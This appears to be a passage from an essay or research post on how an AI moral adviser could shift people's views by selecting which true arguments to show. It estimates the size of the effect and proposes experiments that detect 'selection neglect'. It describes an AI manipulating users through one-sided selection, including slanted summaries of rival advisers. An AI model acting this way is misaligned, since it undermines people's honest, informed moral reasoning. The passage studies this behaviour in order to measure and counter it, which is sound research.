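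Other sources should limit a selective adviser's influence, since few people would take all their moral arguments from a single source. Friends, books and religious communities supply considerations that the adviser leaves out, provided they don't share its blind spots. Rival advisers could do the same if people consulted them. In the scenario in *AI as IA*, people consult several AI advisers and ask their moral adviser to help balance what the others tell them. That would weaken the protection, because the moral adviser could sum up its rivals' advice selectively.

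Warnings roughly halved attitude change in the political experiments, and a moral adviser could come with one too. But its developers couldn't warn people about an accidental bias they hadn't noticed.

The overall size of the effect is a guess. The Hong Kong conversations moved moral ratings by the equivalent of 6 to 16 points out of 100, but some of that shift may have come from deference, false claims or the benefits of discussion. Selection alone would probably have a smaller effect, so a few points per conversation seems a reasonable estimate for an adviser that people don't suspect of taking sides. A warning or a good opponent might halve that. None of these experiments shows the effect of years of advice, which would matter far more to a long reflection than the effect of any one conversation.

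### Measuring neglect without a correct moral answer

As with political questions, researchers can't calculate a response gap for a moral view without a right answer to compare it with. If there are objective moral facts, a right answer exists, but researchers can't look it up. If what is right depends on a person's own values, the best benchmark may be the view that person would reach after considering everything relevant. But that view may depend on the order in which the person meets the arguments, and then there is no single benchmark.

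Even so, researchers could detect selection neglect without knowing which moral view is right. Let *V* be the view a person will hold after seeing the whole pool of considerations, and let *m* be the selected message they see first. A sophisticated receiver trying to predict *V* will hold the view E[*V* | *m*], which allows for how the adviser chose *m*. When such receivers later see the rest of the pool, some will move up and others down, but their average change will be zero.

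Suppose people start at 50, rise to 60 after a one-sided conversation and fall back to 52 after seeing everything the adviser left out. Sophisticated receivers would on average have risen only to 52 after the conversation, so the other 8 points would be a sign of neglect. People may also give extra weight to whatever they heard last, so a second group should see the two parts in the opposite order, and a third should see all the information at once.

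The test assumes people hold moral views as beliefs they could be wrong about. Someone who only reports a feeling about an act isn't predicting how they will feel later, so a later change of feeling wouldn't be an error. Researchers could instead ask for a prediction that has a correct answer. People who have heard one side of a moral question could predict the average verdict of those who have heard both, as the students did with jurors' votes. They could also estimate the facts their view depends on, such as how many farm animals live indoors.

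Researchers often ask whether people endorse their new views. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with an AI system, counts a change of position as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view represents their own values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats the problem of distinguishing moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question. Endorsement is a sensible test of whether someone feels pressured, but a selective adviser could easily pass it. People who have heard only true statements, and don't know what is missing, may sincerely endorse a view they would give up after hearing the rest.
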